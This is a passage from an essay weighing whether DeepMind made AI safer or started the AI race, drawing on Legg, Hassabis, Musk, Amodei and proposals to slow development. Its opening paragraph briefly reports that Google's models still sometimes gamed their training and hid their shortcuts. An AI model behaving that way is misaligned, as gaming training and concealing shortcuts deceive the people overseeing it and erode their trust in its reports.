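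A solution is hard to define. As Legg said, language models understand human values quite well. But that was only part of the problem, and in late 2026 Google's own models still sometimes gamed their training or hid their shortcuts. If "solved" means a method that people can trust on systems more capable than humans, a 70% chance by 2028 now looks too high.

### Did DeepMind make AI safer or start the race?

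The case for DeepMind is that it made AGI safety respectable and helped to invent some of its methods. Legg told Patel that DeepMind, as the first AGI company, had always had a safety group, and that its papers gave the subject some credibility when even "AGI" was a fringe term. Other companies adopted the method from the work on human preferences, which is good evidence of influence. It is less clear that the work made AI safer, because the method also made chatbots pleasant enough to sell, which brought more money and more competitors into the field.

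The Millicosm *Book review* calls DeepMind's founders "the team that would inaugurate the AI race". OpenAI's history is the strongest evidence for this. Hassabis's warning helped interest Musk in the dangers of AI. Musk then failed to buy DeepMind and helped found its chief rival. Mallaby writes that, for people who believed in a single safe project, OpenAI's founding "represented the Fall". Around 2019, Hassabis also reportedly declined OpenAI's offer to form a joint venture in advanced AI, so DeepMind had some part in keeping the efforts separate.

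The race became much faster after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. Mallaby says that the reasons for going slowly then "crumbled", and Hassabis told him a few months later, "This is wartime". DeepMind had underestimated how much language models would improve with size, and by this stage it had fallen behind and was reacting. Legg accepts that DeepMind sped up AI, but points out that the company had nothing to do with ImageNet, the image collection on which results in 2012 drew investors to neural networks. Somebody would probably have started a serious AGI company within a few years anyway. That company might have had no safety team, though it might also not have alarmed Musk.

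In 2011 Legg had feared an arms race among latecomers, but much of the actual race came from people who had worried early and agreed with him. Musk helped to start OpenAI because he feared what Google would do with AGI. Amodei, who had talked with Legg about AGI safety on and off since about 2005, left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, another competitor. Each could use Legg's 2008 argument that a careful group should build AGI before a careless one does, and consider his own group the careful one. The argument doesn't limit how many people may act on it, and this seems a more serious flaw than any single decision DeepMind made.

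A slowdown that applied to everyone would avoid this problem. Daniel Colson, who runs the AI Policy Institute, told TIME in 2023 that the risks Legg acknowledged justified halting the development of ever more powerful AI. Legg did not go that far. But in September 2026, when Amodei proposed releasing frontier models more slowly without stopping research, Legg said the idea was worth considering and that people needed to seriously discuss how to do it.
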